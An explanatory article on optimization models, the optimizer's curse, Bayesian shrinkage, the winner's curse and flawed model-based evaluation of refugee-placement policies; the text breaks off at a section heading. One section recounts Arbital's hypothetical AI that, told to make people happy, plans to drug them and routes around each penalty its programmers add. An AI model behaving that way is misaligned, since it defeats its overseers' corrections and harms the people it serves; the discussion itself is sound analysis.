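# The optimizer's curse and how operations research handles solvers that exploit model errors

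## Optimization models, solvers and the question about AI

Operations research uses mathematical models to help organizations make decisions, such as which warehouses to open or how to staff a hospital. Jensen (2004), in *Operations Research Models and Methods*, calls it a discipline "explicitly devoted to aiding decision makers". *Operations Research & Analytics*, a page from INFORMS, the field's professional society in the United States, also defines it by the better decisions it is meant to produce.

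Much of operations research is optimization. A person writes a decision down as a mathematical problem, called a model or formulation, with a quantity to maximize or minimize and a list of limits. Software called a solver then finds the best answer. Every model differs from the world somewhere, and because the solver picks whatever plan scores best in the model, it tends to pick plans that the model's errors make look better than they are. One form of this is the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. Practitioners have faced such problems since the 1940s, and some people who worry about advanced AI describe a danger that looks quite similar.

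In 1947, the mathematician George Dantzig developed the simplex method, a procedure for solving what are now called linear programs. In the interview on INFORMS's *George Dantzig* page, he named the logistics of the Berlin Airlift and the search for the cheapest adequate diet as two early applications that people solved by hand. The diet problem had 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements. Nine clerks with desk calculators took a total of about 120 working days to solve it, Dantzig recalled in his 1990 essay *The Diet Problem* (quoted in Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem*, 2025). Solvers now handle problems with millions of variables, according to *It Was a Magical Box* (Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell, 2025).

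### A linear program for a printer factory

Most of what follows uses a small example from NL4OPT, a collection of optimization problems stated in ordinary language. Lawless and colleagues also use this example, as does Zhang (2025) in *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling*.

An office supply company makes color printers and black-and-white printers. One team can make at most 20 color printers a day, and another team can make at most 30 black-and-white ones. Every printer also needs a paper tray, and the one machine that installs them can handle at most 35 printers a day in total. A color printer earns $200 and a black-and-white printer earns $70. How many of each should the company make?

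Write C for the number of color printers per day and B for the number of black-and-white printers. The problem is then:

```
maximize    200C + 70B
subject to  C ≤ 20
            B ≤ 30
            C + B ≤ 35
            C ≥ 0,  B ≥ 0
```

C and B are the decision variables, the quantities the company is free to choose. The first line is the objective, and the remaining lines are the constraints. The last line rules out negative production. *Production Models* (Fourer, Gay and Kernighan, 2003), a textbook chapter on the modeling language AMPL, points out that these lower limits are obvious to a person, but the modeler has to write them down for a computer.

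In a linear program, the objective and every constraint are built from sums of the variables, each multiplied by a fixed number. So the twentieth color printer earns as much as the first and takes as much time on the tray machine. Formulas that multiply one variable by another or include a volume discount don't fit this definition.

Any pair of numbers that satisfies all the constraints is a feasible plan, and the feasible plans together make up the feasible region. On a graph with color printers on the horizontal axis and black-and-white printers on the vertical, the region is a five-sided figure. In whole printers it contains 531 plans. The optimum is the feasible plan with the highest profit, and if a linear program like this one has an optimum at all, it has one at a corner of the region. The reason is that profit changes at a constant rate along any straight line. From a plan in the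 middle, one can keep moving in some direction that does not lower profit until a constraint gets in the way, and then slide along that constraint to a corner. So only five plans need checking:

| Color printers | Black-and-white printers | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 20 | 0 | $4,000 |
| 20 | 15 | $5,050 |
| 5 | 30 | $3,100 |
| 0 | 30 | $2,100 |

The best plan is to make 20 color printers and 15 black-and-white ones, for a profit of $5,050 a day. Profit is 200C + 70B, which equals 130C + 70(C + B). Since C is at most 20 and C + B is at most 35, profit cannot exceed 130 × 20 + 70 × 35, or $5,050, which this plan reaches. Lawless and colleagues also require both quantities to be whole numbers. That requirement generally makes a problem much harder to solve, but it doesn't change the answer here because the best plan without it already uses whole numbers.

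*Economic Networks* (2022) gives the standard form that most linear programming software accepts: minimize a weighted sum of the variables, subject to equations, inequalities, and a lower and upper bound on each variable. To fit the printer problem into that form, the modeler writes the profits as negative costs, −200 and −70. The tray constraint has coefficients 1 and 1 and a limit of 35. The bounds are 0 and 20 for one variable and 0 and 30 for the other. The solver receives these nine numbers and no information about printers or paper trays. Zhang's version mislabels the limits on what each of the two teams can produce as "cost" constraints, but the mistake is harmless because the solver never uses the labels.

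### Three kinds of model error

A model error is any difference between the formulation and the real problem. The simplest kind is a wrong number. Suppose the accountants forgot about warranty repairs and a color printer really earns $150. The company then makes $4,050 a day instead of the expected $5,050, but making 20 color printers and 15 black-and-white ones is still the best plan. This is true as long as a color printer earns more than a black-and-white one, since both take one slot on the tray machine. If a color printer really earns $60, both the forecast and the plan are wrong. The plan earns $2,250, while making 5 color printers and 30 black-and-white ones would earn $2,400. Some error of this kind is always present. A transportation analyst with more than a decade of experience told Lawless and colleagues that data are "never completely accurate", and that the question is how good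 they have to be.

Missing or wrong structure is a second kind of error. The numbers may all be right, but the formulation lacks a constraint, or its objective omits something the company cares about. If the modeler never hears about the tray machine, the solver returns a plan for 20 color and 30 black-and-white printers, with a profit of $6,100, and the factory has to put 50 printers a day through a machine that takes 35. The same analyst said that "99% of the time, something was not included in the model", and that this usually comes out when the customer objects to a plan for a reason nobody had mentioned.

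A structural error can also have no effect until another number in the model changes. Suppose the modeler has left out the constraint that forbids negative production, and the company expands its color team so that it can make 40 color printers a day. The right plan is now 35 color printers and no black-and-white ones, for $7,000. The solver returns 40 color printers and minus 5 black-and-white ones, for $7,650. This plan meets the tray constraint because 40 minus 5 is 35. Each negative black-and-white printer makes room for one more color printer. The omission had no effect on the original problem because the best plan there was far from zero for both products.

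Finally, the data may change in response to the decision. *Economic Networks* sets out a similar factory problem and treats prices, labor hours and machine time as fixed, which is reasonable for a firm too small to affect its market. But suppose the printer company has been making 10 color printers and 25 black-and-white ones a day, that color printers did earn $200 each at that volume, and that every additional color printer per day lowers the profit on all of them by $8. Once the company moves to 20 color printers a day, each earns only $120, and the supposedly optimal plan earns $3,450 a day, less than the $3,750 from the old plan. The best plan under these conditions is 13 color printers and 22 black-and-white ones, which earns $3,828.

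One could also class this as a structural error, since a better formulation would include how profit falls with volume. Keeping it separate is useful because checking the data would not expose it. The $200 figure was correct when the accountants measured it and became wrong when the company acted on it.

### Who does what

The modeler writes the formulation, inspects the solution and revises the formulation. The solver finds the best solution to the written problem and returns it, with no other access to the world. Fourer and colleagues show the whole exchange for a steel mill that has 40 hours of rolling time to divide between two products. The modeler types in the formulation and the command "solve", and gets back a profit of $192,000 and, on request, the quantities to produce, which are 6,000 tons of one product and 1,400 tons of the other. No steel moves until someone at the mill looks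 at those numbers and decides to follow them.

Lawless and colleagues interviewed 15 people who build optimization models in fields including manufacturing, logistics, health care and defense. In some projects, the finished product was the solution itself, such as a schedule or routing plan. In others, the developers had to build the model into the client's existing systems, then monitor and update it. Much of the work took place outside the solver. Modelers spent long stretches working out what the client wanted and cleaning data. Later they showed trial solutions to people who knew the work, and they routinely revised the model in response to objections. Fourer and colleagues say that getting the model and the data right is by far the hardest part, and that solving the problem afterward takes only a solver and enough computing power.

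Software has begun to write some optimization models. Zhang had DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, turn problems stated in words into formulations and code. Its accuracy on the NL4OPT benchmark rose from 78.8 to 92.3 percent when it also reviewed and corrected its own work. On IndustryOR, a set of 100 problems drawn from industry, the same self-review raised accuracy from 37 to 50 percent.

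### Two claims about AI

The worry about advanced AI that most resembles these problems appears on Arbital, a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, set out ideas about why it is hard to give a powerful system a safe goal. Two of those ideas are relevant here.

Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, a page that Yudkowsky last edited in March 2016, claims that when a capable system maximizes a goal that sounds sensible, the highest-scoring result is often an extreme case that the goal's author did not intend and might not even recognize as an instance of the goal. The page's first example starts from an early suggestion by the researcher Bill Hibbard that AI systems could learn to make people smile, with pictures of smiling humans as the training material. Yudkowsky replied that the true maximum would be a universe tiled with microscopic smiley faces. If the goal is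 to maximize the number of smiles and their size is not specified, the smallest possible smiles score highest. Arbital credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values.

For linear programs, the first half of this claim is a theorem. The best plan for the printer factory lies at a corner, and there is nothing wrong with it, because the constraints that form the corner describe real limits. The solution with minus 5 printers also lies at a corner, but that corner exists only because a constraint is missing. Yudkowsky also claims that human values are so complicated that a goal written for a powerful system will almost always be missing something of this sort, and that simple repairs will not fix it.

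The reason to doubt the repairs is a problem that Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes, in which an optimizer barred from one unwanted solution moves to the most similar one still allowed. In the factory, if only the plan of 20 and 15 is forbidden, the best remaining plan in whole printers is 20 and 14, for $4,980. The new plan scores well for the same reasons as the old one. Arbital's own example is an imagined AI system with the goal of making people happy, which at some level of ability begins planning to give them heroin. When the programmers add a penalty for heroin, the system switches to cocaine. When they penalize every drug on the official schedule, it starts to design a new one. Later versions of the plan include paying humans to administer the drug and running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily.

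According to the Arbital page, the problem arises only if the system is running a search that can reach the neighboring solution, the range of options is too rich for anyone to describe all the neighbors, and the designers cannot state exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, and so does a factory with 531 possible plans. Arbital also warns that patches may appear to work on a weak system and then fail on a stronger one, which has more options to search.

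Someone who doubts all this can point to operations research. Solvers have been maximizing imperfectly stated objectives since 1947. They search far more plans than any person could and routinely return extreme solutions, and modelers themselves say that the first formulation nearly always leaves something out. Modelers then add a constraint or correct a number, which is the kind of patch Yudkowsky distrusts, and hospitals and logistics firms rely on the results. When Dantzig wrote a linear program to plan a weight-loss diet, the solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. He read the figure to his wife over the telephone, and she laughed. He then struck vinegar off the list of foods and ran the program again. A reader's comment under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about chatbots: the people who write the patches know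 the system well enough to tell when they should fix the model instead. On the doubter's view, an AI system's strange solutions would be ordinary errors that people could correct in the same way. Another explanation for the good record is that solvers could only propose plans, so people could reject a bad one before anyone acted on it.

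## Why the best-looking option disappoints

A plan to make minus 5 printers is obviously wrong, but a solver can also exploit model errors to produce a plan that looks sensible and whose forecast is too optimistic. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when the analyst makes no systematic mistakes.

Smith and Winkler wrote about decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of each of an organization's options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They define an option's true value as the figure the analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A real study might cost $50,000, while finding the true value would cost millions, so the estimates contain errors. Smith and Winkler assume that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors would average out to zero if analysts could repeat the study of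 an option many times. Even so, an organization that follows the recommendations will, on average, get less value than the analysts estimated.

An option can rank first because it is good, because the study overestimated it, or both. Options that the study underestimated tend to lose, so their errors usually go unnoticed. Van Zwet and Cator (2021) point out in *The significance filter, the winner's curse and the need to shrink* that properties such as unbiasedness hold only before anyone has seen the data. They do not hold for a result picked because it is large.

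### The proof

Write μ for an option's true value and V for its estimate. Let * mark the option with the highest estimate, and let b mark the option that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that fits on one line:

```
V* − μ*  ≥  V* − μb  ≥  Vb − μb
```

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b. The second holds because no option has a higher estimate than V*. Which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so the error on the right, Vb − μb, averages zero. The quantity on the left, the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value, must therefore average zero or more. This average is the expected disappointment, and it is greater than zero if there is any chance that another option will get a higher estimate than b.

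The proof assumes only that the estimates are unbiased. The errors can have any size and any distribution, and the errors for different options can be related.

### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The errors in the estimates are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If you choose the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will average 0.85. All three estimates are too low only one time in eight, so the highest is too high the other seven times. If the printer company considers three sites for a new factory, each truly worth $10 million, and its estimates have a standard deviation of $1 million, the highest estimate will average $10.85 million.

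The disappointment grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. It is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, quotes Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, which gives a figure of about 2 for thirty options. Even a million options would give a little less than 5, as long as the errors are normal and independent.

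Equal true values are the worst case, since then even perfect estimates could not tell the options apart. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with a standard deviation of 1 for the errors. An error in the simulation made the published disappointment figures much too low. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed the problem, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives the right numbers:

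| Separation Δ | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 59% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a separation of 1.0, the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time, yet the expected disappointment is 0.54, more than twice the printed figure. Some of that disappointment comes from picking the wrong option, and some occurs because even the best option is more likely to be picked when the study has overestimated it.

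Shared errors reduce the disappointment. Suppose two options have the same true value and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case an overestimated option is chosen. If the two estimates always err in the same direction, that chance falls to 50 percent and the expected disappointment is zero. Smith and Winkler expect options to share some errors in practice. For example, different ways of developing an oil field may all depend on one estimate of how much oil is there.

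The plans in a linear program nearly always share errors, because the same few numbers go into all of them, but the curse still applies. Suppose that both kinds of printer really earn $100, and that the accountants' figure for each is equally likely to be $80 or $120. Any plan for 35 printers then really earns $3,500, and the forecast for any particular plan is right on average. But the solver chooses a plan with as many as possible of whichever printer has the higher figure. Its forecasts in the four equally likely cases are $4,200, $4,000, $3,600 and $2,800, which average $3,650, so the expected disappointment is $150 a day. With the original profits of $200 and $70, errors of $20 could never change the plan, so there would be no expected disappointment.

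### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst writes down a prior, a probability distribution for the true values of options of this kind. The analyst then treats each option's estimate as evidence about where its true value lies in that distribution.

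The mathematics is simple if everything is normal. Suppose the true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, and the study's error has standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, once the study has produced the estimate V, the probability density of a true value μ is proportional to

```
exp(−(μ − m)² / 2τ²)  ×  exp(−(V − μ)² / 2σ²)
```

The first factor comes from the prior, and the second measures how likely the study was to produce V if the true value is μ. Their product is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ², and solving for μ gives the adjusted value:

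```
adjusted value = m + w(V − m),   where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)
```

The weight w is between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when the study is precise and the options vary a lot, so the estimate barely changes. When the study is noisy and the options are much alike, w is near 0 and the adjusted value is close to the average. Statisticians call this adjustment toward the average shrinkage.

For example, suppose the prior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Option A has an estimate of 10 with an error of 1, and option B has an estimate of 12 with an error of 4.

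| | Estimate | Error | Weight | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 1 | 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 | 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 |
| Option B | 12 | 4 | 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 | 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.4 |

B has the higher estimate, but A is the better choice by 2.6. An option truly worth 12 would be 3.5 standard deviations above average, so B is much more likely to be a fairly ordinary option whose study overestimated its value.

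If the prior is right, choosing the option with the highest adjusted value leads to no disappointment on average. An option's adjusted value is its average true value given all the estimates. This is also true of the chosen option, because the choice depends only on the estimates. Smith and Winkler describe this as a matter of "proper conditioning". The raw estimates are unbiased given the true values, but the decision maker knows only the estimates and so needs values that are unbiased given those, as the adjusted ones are.

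### When the curse changes the choice

If every option has the same normal prior and the same normal error, every estimate gets the same weight and the ranking doesn't change, so the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. The curse then affects only the accuracy of the forecast, although an inaccurate forecast can be expensive for a company that has already borrowed against it.

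The statistician Andrew Gelman describes a case of this kind in a July 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*. A decision tree starts with uncertainty about which of several situations will arise, and in each situation someone has to choose between two options whose payoffs are also uncertain. Choosing the option with the higher estimated payoff is reasonable, but averaging the chosen options' estimates across situations overstates the value of the whole tree. With two equally good options and independent normal errors, the excess is 0.56 standard deviations in every situation, so averaging over more situations doesn't reduce it. This would matter to a company that uses the total to decide whether to enter a business.

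Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu worked on the problem independently of Smith and Winkler, and tried two corrections in a 2007 paper. The parametric bootstrap treats the fitted values as the truth, simulates new data from them, and measures how much selection inflates the result. Hierarchical Bayes is a form of shrinkage in which the analyst estimates the prior from the whole collection of payoffs.

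The choice itself can change when one of the options is much better understood than the others. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, considers a manager who knows exactly what the current policy is worth and has only an estimate for a new one. Call the value of the current policy s. Setting the adjusted value of the new policy equal to s gives the estimate at which the manager should be indifferent:

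```
threshold = s + (σ²/τ²)(s − m)
```

Suppose the current policy is worth 100, new policies are worth 90 on average with a standard deviation of 15, and the estimates have a standard error of 15. The manager should then turn down any new policy with an estimate below 110. If the standard error is 40, the threshold rises to 171. An outsider who compares the raw estimates would think the manager was far too cautious.

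When some estimates are less reliable than others, picking the highest estimate favors the options that analysts know least about. One reader of the LessWrong post illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One box is labeled 50 and contains 50 coins. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but their labels can be off by as much as 19 in either direction. When the reader generated the errors at random, five of the nine labels came out above 50, and the highest was 60. Someone who picks the box labeled 60 gets 45 coins, 15 fewer than estimated and 5 fewer than in the box labeled 50.

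Researchers who run randomized experiments also have to distinguish between estimating an option's value accurately and choosing the best option. *Valuing Winners* (May 2026) separates bias in the winner's estimated value from regret, the loss from not having chosen the best option. It shows that the best correction depends on which of these the decision maker wants to reduce.

### Heavy-tailed errors

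The formula for w assumes normal errors, which almost never exceed a few standard deviations. Heavy-tailed errors are usually small but occasionally enormous. Suppose the prior still has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and that a study's error normally has a standard deviation of 1, but one study in twenty contains a blunder that raises it to 20. Bayes' rule then adjusts an estimate of 10 to 8.7, but an estimate of 15 to only 5.2. This is because the higher estimate is about 99 percent likely to come from a study with a blunder, and such a study carries almost no information about the option.

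So heavy tails can reverse a ranking even when every option has gone through the same kind of study. They also make a wider search riskier. With thirty options, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one study contains a blunder, and if a blunder greatly inflates an option's estimate, that option will usually rank first.

How much to adjust an estimate also depends on how the true values are distributed. If a few options really are far better than the rest, a very high estimate needs a smaller reduction than the normal formula gives. Rasmusen also describes cases in which an estimate above the average should not be lowered at all. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 93 and 103 and the error is never more than 2. If the estimate is 100, every true value between 98 and 102 is equally likely, so the adjusted value is still 100. If the most common true value is above the average,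 a precise estimate between the two may need to be raised.

### The objection that the prior is a guess

Ben-Haim questions where the Bayesian remedy's probability distributions come from. Several readers of the LessWrong post had the same doubt. One thought the remedy might only mask old mistakes, since the adjusted values still depend on people's prior estimates and their judgment of how uncertain the study is.

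This is a fair objection, but a prior doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful. In the example with options A and B, doubling the prior's standard deviation to 4 raises B's adjusted value from 6.4 to 8.5, still below A's 9.7. B overtakes A only if the standard deviation is above 6, or if the prior mean is above 9.3. Taking the estimates at face value also assumes a prior, in effect one under which a true value of a million is as plausible as one of 5.

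The guarantee of no disappointment is more sensitive to errors in the prior than the ranking is. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that works through Smith and Winkler's argument, notes that the guarantee fails if the assumed prior differs from the true one. For instance, if the options vary less than the analyst assumed, the analyst shrinks the estimates too little and some of the disappointment remains.

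One answer is to estimate the prior from experience. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) suggests collecting many similar past studies and estimating how large true effects tend to be relative to the error in measuring them. A new study can then use that distribution as its prior. This is practical for organizations that repeatedly make the same kind of decision. Meta, for example, runs many randomized experiments comparing versions of a product (A/B tests) and launches the versions that do well.

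*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), an early account of a method developed for Meta, warned that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably even more so for selected results. The method therefore adjusts the amount of shrinkage to each experiment's characteristics. A later version of the paper (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and on Meta's data, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

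An analyst facing a decision unlike any earlier one has no such collection to draw on. Shrinkage also requires the analyst to know roughly how large the errors are, and some kinds of model error don't show up in any error estimate. If nobody tells the modeler about the tray machine, the forecast of $6,100 for 50 printers a day may come with a very small margin of error, and shrinkage will hardly change it.

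### Earlier versions of the idea

Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse, but people in several fields had already noticed it. In 1974, Keith Brown pointed out that a firm that considers many investment projects and funds only a few tends to earn less than projected, even if the projections are unbiased across all the projects it considered. Ten years later, J. R. Harrison and J. G. March described what they called postdecision surprise, the gap between what a decision maker expects and what happens. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, illustrates their point with a university department hiring a professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better its choice will be, and the more likely the new professor is to fall short of expectations. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) extends the idea to decisions optimized against a sample of possible outcomes, and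 *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) extends it to decisions based on learned models.

The evidence from real investment decisions is mixed. Rasmusen cites a survey of financial officers at large American companies in which 80 percent thought the revenue forecasts in project proposals were too high. Of these, 37 percent thought the exaggeration was intentional and 36 percent attributed it to inexperience, although choosing among projects would produce some disappointment even without either. At the World Bank, the average return that staff predicted for projects rose from 17 percent in 1968 to 29 percent in 1980, while later estimates of the actual returns averaged 16 percent. This fits the curse, but Rasmusen notes that pressure from an executive who wanted more lending may explain the rise. A study of 57 new products and processes at one large company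 found no such pattern. Forecasts were too optimistic for 26 of them, too pessimistic for 25 and within 10 percent of the outcome for the other six.

Oil companies met the problem before Brown wrote about it. In 1971, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico had paid so poorly. Suppose several companies bid for the same tract, and each has an unbiased estimate of how much the oil there is worth. The company with the highest estimate will tend to win, and its estimate will tend to be too high. Thaler describes a severe form of this winner's curse, in which the winner loses money, and a milder form, in which the winner earns less than expected. The milder form is very close to the optimizer's curse, except that the auction selects among several companies' estimates of one tract, while a decision analyst selects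 among estimates of several options.

A careful bidder therefore has to ask what the tract is worth given that everyone else bid less for it. Capen and his colleagues wrote that a bidder who beats two or three rivals may feel fine, but one who beats 50 should feel "ill". Capen later told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that they modeled the estimates with the lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, because they had observed it in the bidding. In 1975, the paper *On Competitive Bidding* in *Operations Research* showed mathematically that their claim held much more generally.

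Later studies of the Gulf leases disagree about whether the bidders lost money overall. One analysis of 1,223 leases from 1954 to 1969 found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease, and 62 percent of the leases were dry. Another analysis of the same sales used a lower discount rate and found that the companies made money overall. Even so, 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less. Texaco should have bid only 15 percent of what it did.

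The laboratory evidence is clearer. In 48 auctions, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson sold business students jars of coins and other small objects, with each jar worth $8. The students' average guess of a jar's value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, small groups of bidders made a profit, but larger groups lost an average of 88 cents per auction, where fully rational bidders would have earned $4.68. People who faced more rivals bid more aggressively, although they should have bid more cautiously.

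When Kagel, Levin and Douglas Dyer ran laboratory auctions, managers from construction firms who bid for contracts as part of their jobs did no better than students. Firms that regularly fell for the winner's curse would soon go bankrupt, so the researchers concluded that the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their own business. Without the theory behind those rules, the managers could not apply them to an unfamiliar auction.

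## When the estimates come from a model fitted to data

In Smith and Winkler's examples, each option has its own estimate, and the errors are noise that would average out over repeated studies. Many organizations now instead fit a predictive model to past records and use it to predict how each person would do under each possible decision. They then choose the policy (a rule that assigns a decision to every person) with the highest predicted total. Often they also use the same model, or a similar one, to estimate how much the policy would improve on current practice. This is called model-based evaluation.

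If the form of a predictive model makes it overestimate outcomes for some group of people, refitting it to fresh data will reproduce the overestimate. By contrast, if a noisy study has overestimated an option, a fresh study will probably expose the mistake. A predictive model's errors can also average zero over past decisions and still be large and positive over the new policy's decisions, because the optimizer picks decisions with high predictions.

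### The usual justifications

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin, includes a survey of the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024. They looked for papers that estimated a model from data, optimized a decision against it and advertised the improvement in the abstract. GPT-5.2 narrowed 875 search results to 111, and the researchers read those and kept 55. Of these, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 used exactly the same fitted model to choose the policy and to judge it. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of the nine accounted for the effect of optimizing. Because the survey covers only papers that advertised an improvement, it doesn't measure how common the practice is across the field.

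Many of the papers offered no justification. Of those that did, 25 cited the model's accuracy and 19 cited its stability, meaning that the results changed little when researchers refitted the model to different subsets of the data. Seven cited calibration, meaning, for example, that among people with a predicted 30 percent chance of finding work, about 30 percent find it. Researchers also argue that past decisions were random or that the model family is flexible enough to include the truth, or they report that they used separate data to choose the policy and to judge it.

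The paper gives two counterexamples to these arguments, which look convincing together. The arguments are that an accurate model fitted to random past decisions should have little bias, and that using separate data should keep the errors that influenced the choice out of the evaluation.

### Misspecification and regularization

One counterexample uses a misspecified model, whose form cannot represent the real process however much data there is. Suppose a drug's benefit rises in a straight line from 0 at no dose to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. Researchers have unlimited data on patients who took random doses between 0 and 1, and they fit a straight line through zero. Least squares sets the slope to the average of dose times benefit divided by the average of the squared dose, which is 33.17 divided by 0.333, or 99.5.

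The line is off by at most 1.5 points for any dose up to 0.99, and it explains 96 percent of the variation in benefit. But a rising line is highest at the end of its range, so the optimizer recommends a dose of 1, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 and the actual benefit is 0. Splitting the data doesn't help, because another unlimited sample gives the same line. Raising the peak can make the false gain arbitrarily large, and moving the peak closer to 1 can make the model arbitrarily accurate.

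Real benefits rarely vanish so suddenly, as the researchers acknowledge. They needed the sudden drop because dose is the only variable in the example. A model that covers dozens of characteristics per person can be wrong in many more places, and each may be too rare to affect its overall accuracy.

A more flexible model can avoid misspecification, but fitting one to limited data usually requires regularization, such as a penalty on large coefficients that keeps the model from fitting noise. In the other counterexample, an agency has placed refugees at random in two cities, A and B, but nearly all of them went to B. Each refugee has a score x, and the true outcome is bx in both cities, so placement makes no difference. The model allows the effect of the score to differ between cities:

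```
prediction in A  =  cx
prediction in B  =  cx + dx
```

The correct values are c = b and d = 0. But because almost everyone is in B, the data determine only that c + d = b. Ridge regression, a common form of regularization, penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, which is smallest when c and d are both b/2. The predictions are then right for B but half the true values for A. If b is 10, a refugee with a score of −1 has a true outcome of −10 in either city, but the model predicts −10 in B and −5 in A.

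The optimizer therefore sends everyone with a negative score to A. If scores are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average predicted gain is about 0.2b, but the actual gain is zero. A model fitted to separate data would divide the coefficient in the same way, so this example satisfies all four justifications. Enough data from A would remove the error, but in this construction A becomes rarer as the dataset grows.

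### A test in which no policy could help

These methods are also used to place refugees. In 2018, Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and others proposed predicting each refugee's chance of employment in every location, then filling the available places to maximize predicted employment. This group and another estimated the increase in employment at between 22 and 75 percent.

The three critics built a simulation with 43 locations that resembled the American data in the 2018 study. They made each refugee's chance of employment the average of two numbers, one for the person and one for the location. If two refugees have personal numbers of 0.6 and 0.2 and two locations have 0.5 and 0.1, the expected number of jobs is 0.7 whichever refugee goes where. So as long as every location is full, no policy can beat random assignment.

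The critics trained each type of model on 33,000 simulated refugees, then used it to optimize the placement of 250 new groups of 1,000. With gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the 2018 study, model-based evaluation showed false gains of around 60 percent. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains. The critics also tried evaluating the policy with models refitted to resampled training data, as the other group had done. The false gain shrank but remained large for gradient-boosted trees, and did not shrink at all for a penalized logistic regression. The simulation shows that this kind of evaluation can indicate a large gain when there is none, though the critics point out that it does not prove the real policies ineffective.

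### Inverse probability weighting

If past decisions were random, analysts can judge a policy without predicting what would have happened under other decisions. Inverse probability weighting uses only the people whose actual decision happens to match the policy's. It gives each of them a weight of one divided by the probability of the decision they received:

```
estimate = (1/N) × sum of Y/p over the people who match
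```

N is the total number of people, Y is a person's outcome, and p is the probability of that person's actual decision. Suppose an agency placed four refugees in city A or B by tossing a coin, so p is 0.5 for all of them:

| Refugee | Policy's choice | Actual city | Employed | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Yes | 1/0.5 = 2 |
| 2 | A | B | Yes | 0 (no match) |
| 3 | B | B | No | 0/0.5 = 0 |
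| 4 | B | A | No | 0 (no match) |

The amounts add up to 2, so the estimated employment rate under the policy is 2/4, or 50 percent. The method is unbiased because each person matches with probability p and is counted as Y/p when they do, so their average contribution is Y. This requires that the analyst know the probabilities, that every decision the policy makes had some chance of occurring, and that one person's placement not affect another's outcome. The policy must also be chosen using other data, or the optimizer can still exploit luck in the outcomes used to evaluate the policy.

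This weighting makes the estimates noisy. If city A had received only 10 percent of refugees, the first refugee would count as 10 and the estimated employment rate would be 250 percent. A common variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N would give 90 percent, which is possible but still depends almost entirely on one person. With 43 locations, matches are rare, and in the critics' simulation the weighted estimates were too noisy to be much use. The critics call this the "medium data" problem, in which about 30,000 records are enough to fit a model that passes the usual checks but not enough to test its policy precisely.

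Augmented inverse probability weighting reduces the noise by starting from a model's prediction for the policy's choice. For people who actually received that choice, it adds a correction of (Y − prediction)/p. If the probabilities are right and the policy and the model come from other data, a bad model makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it.

### The evidence from real refugees

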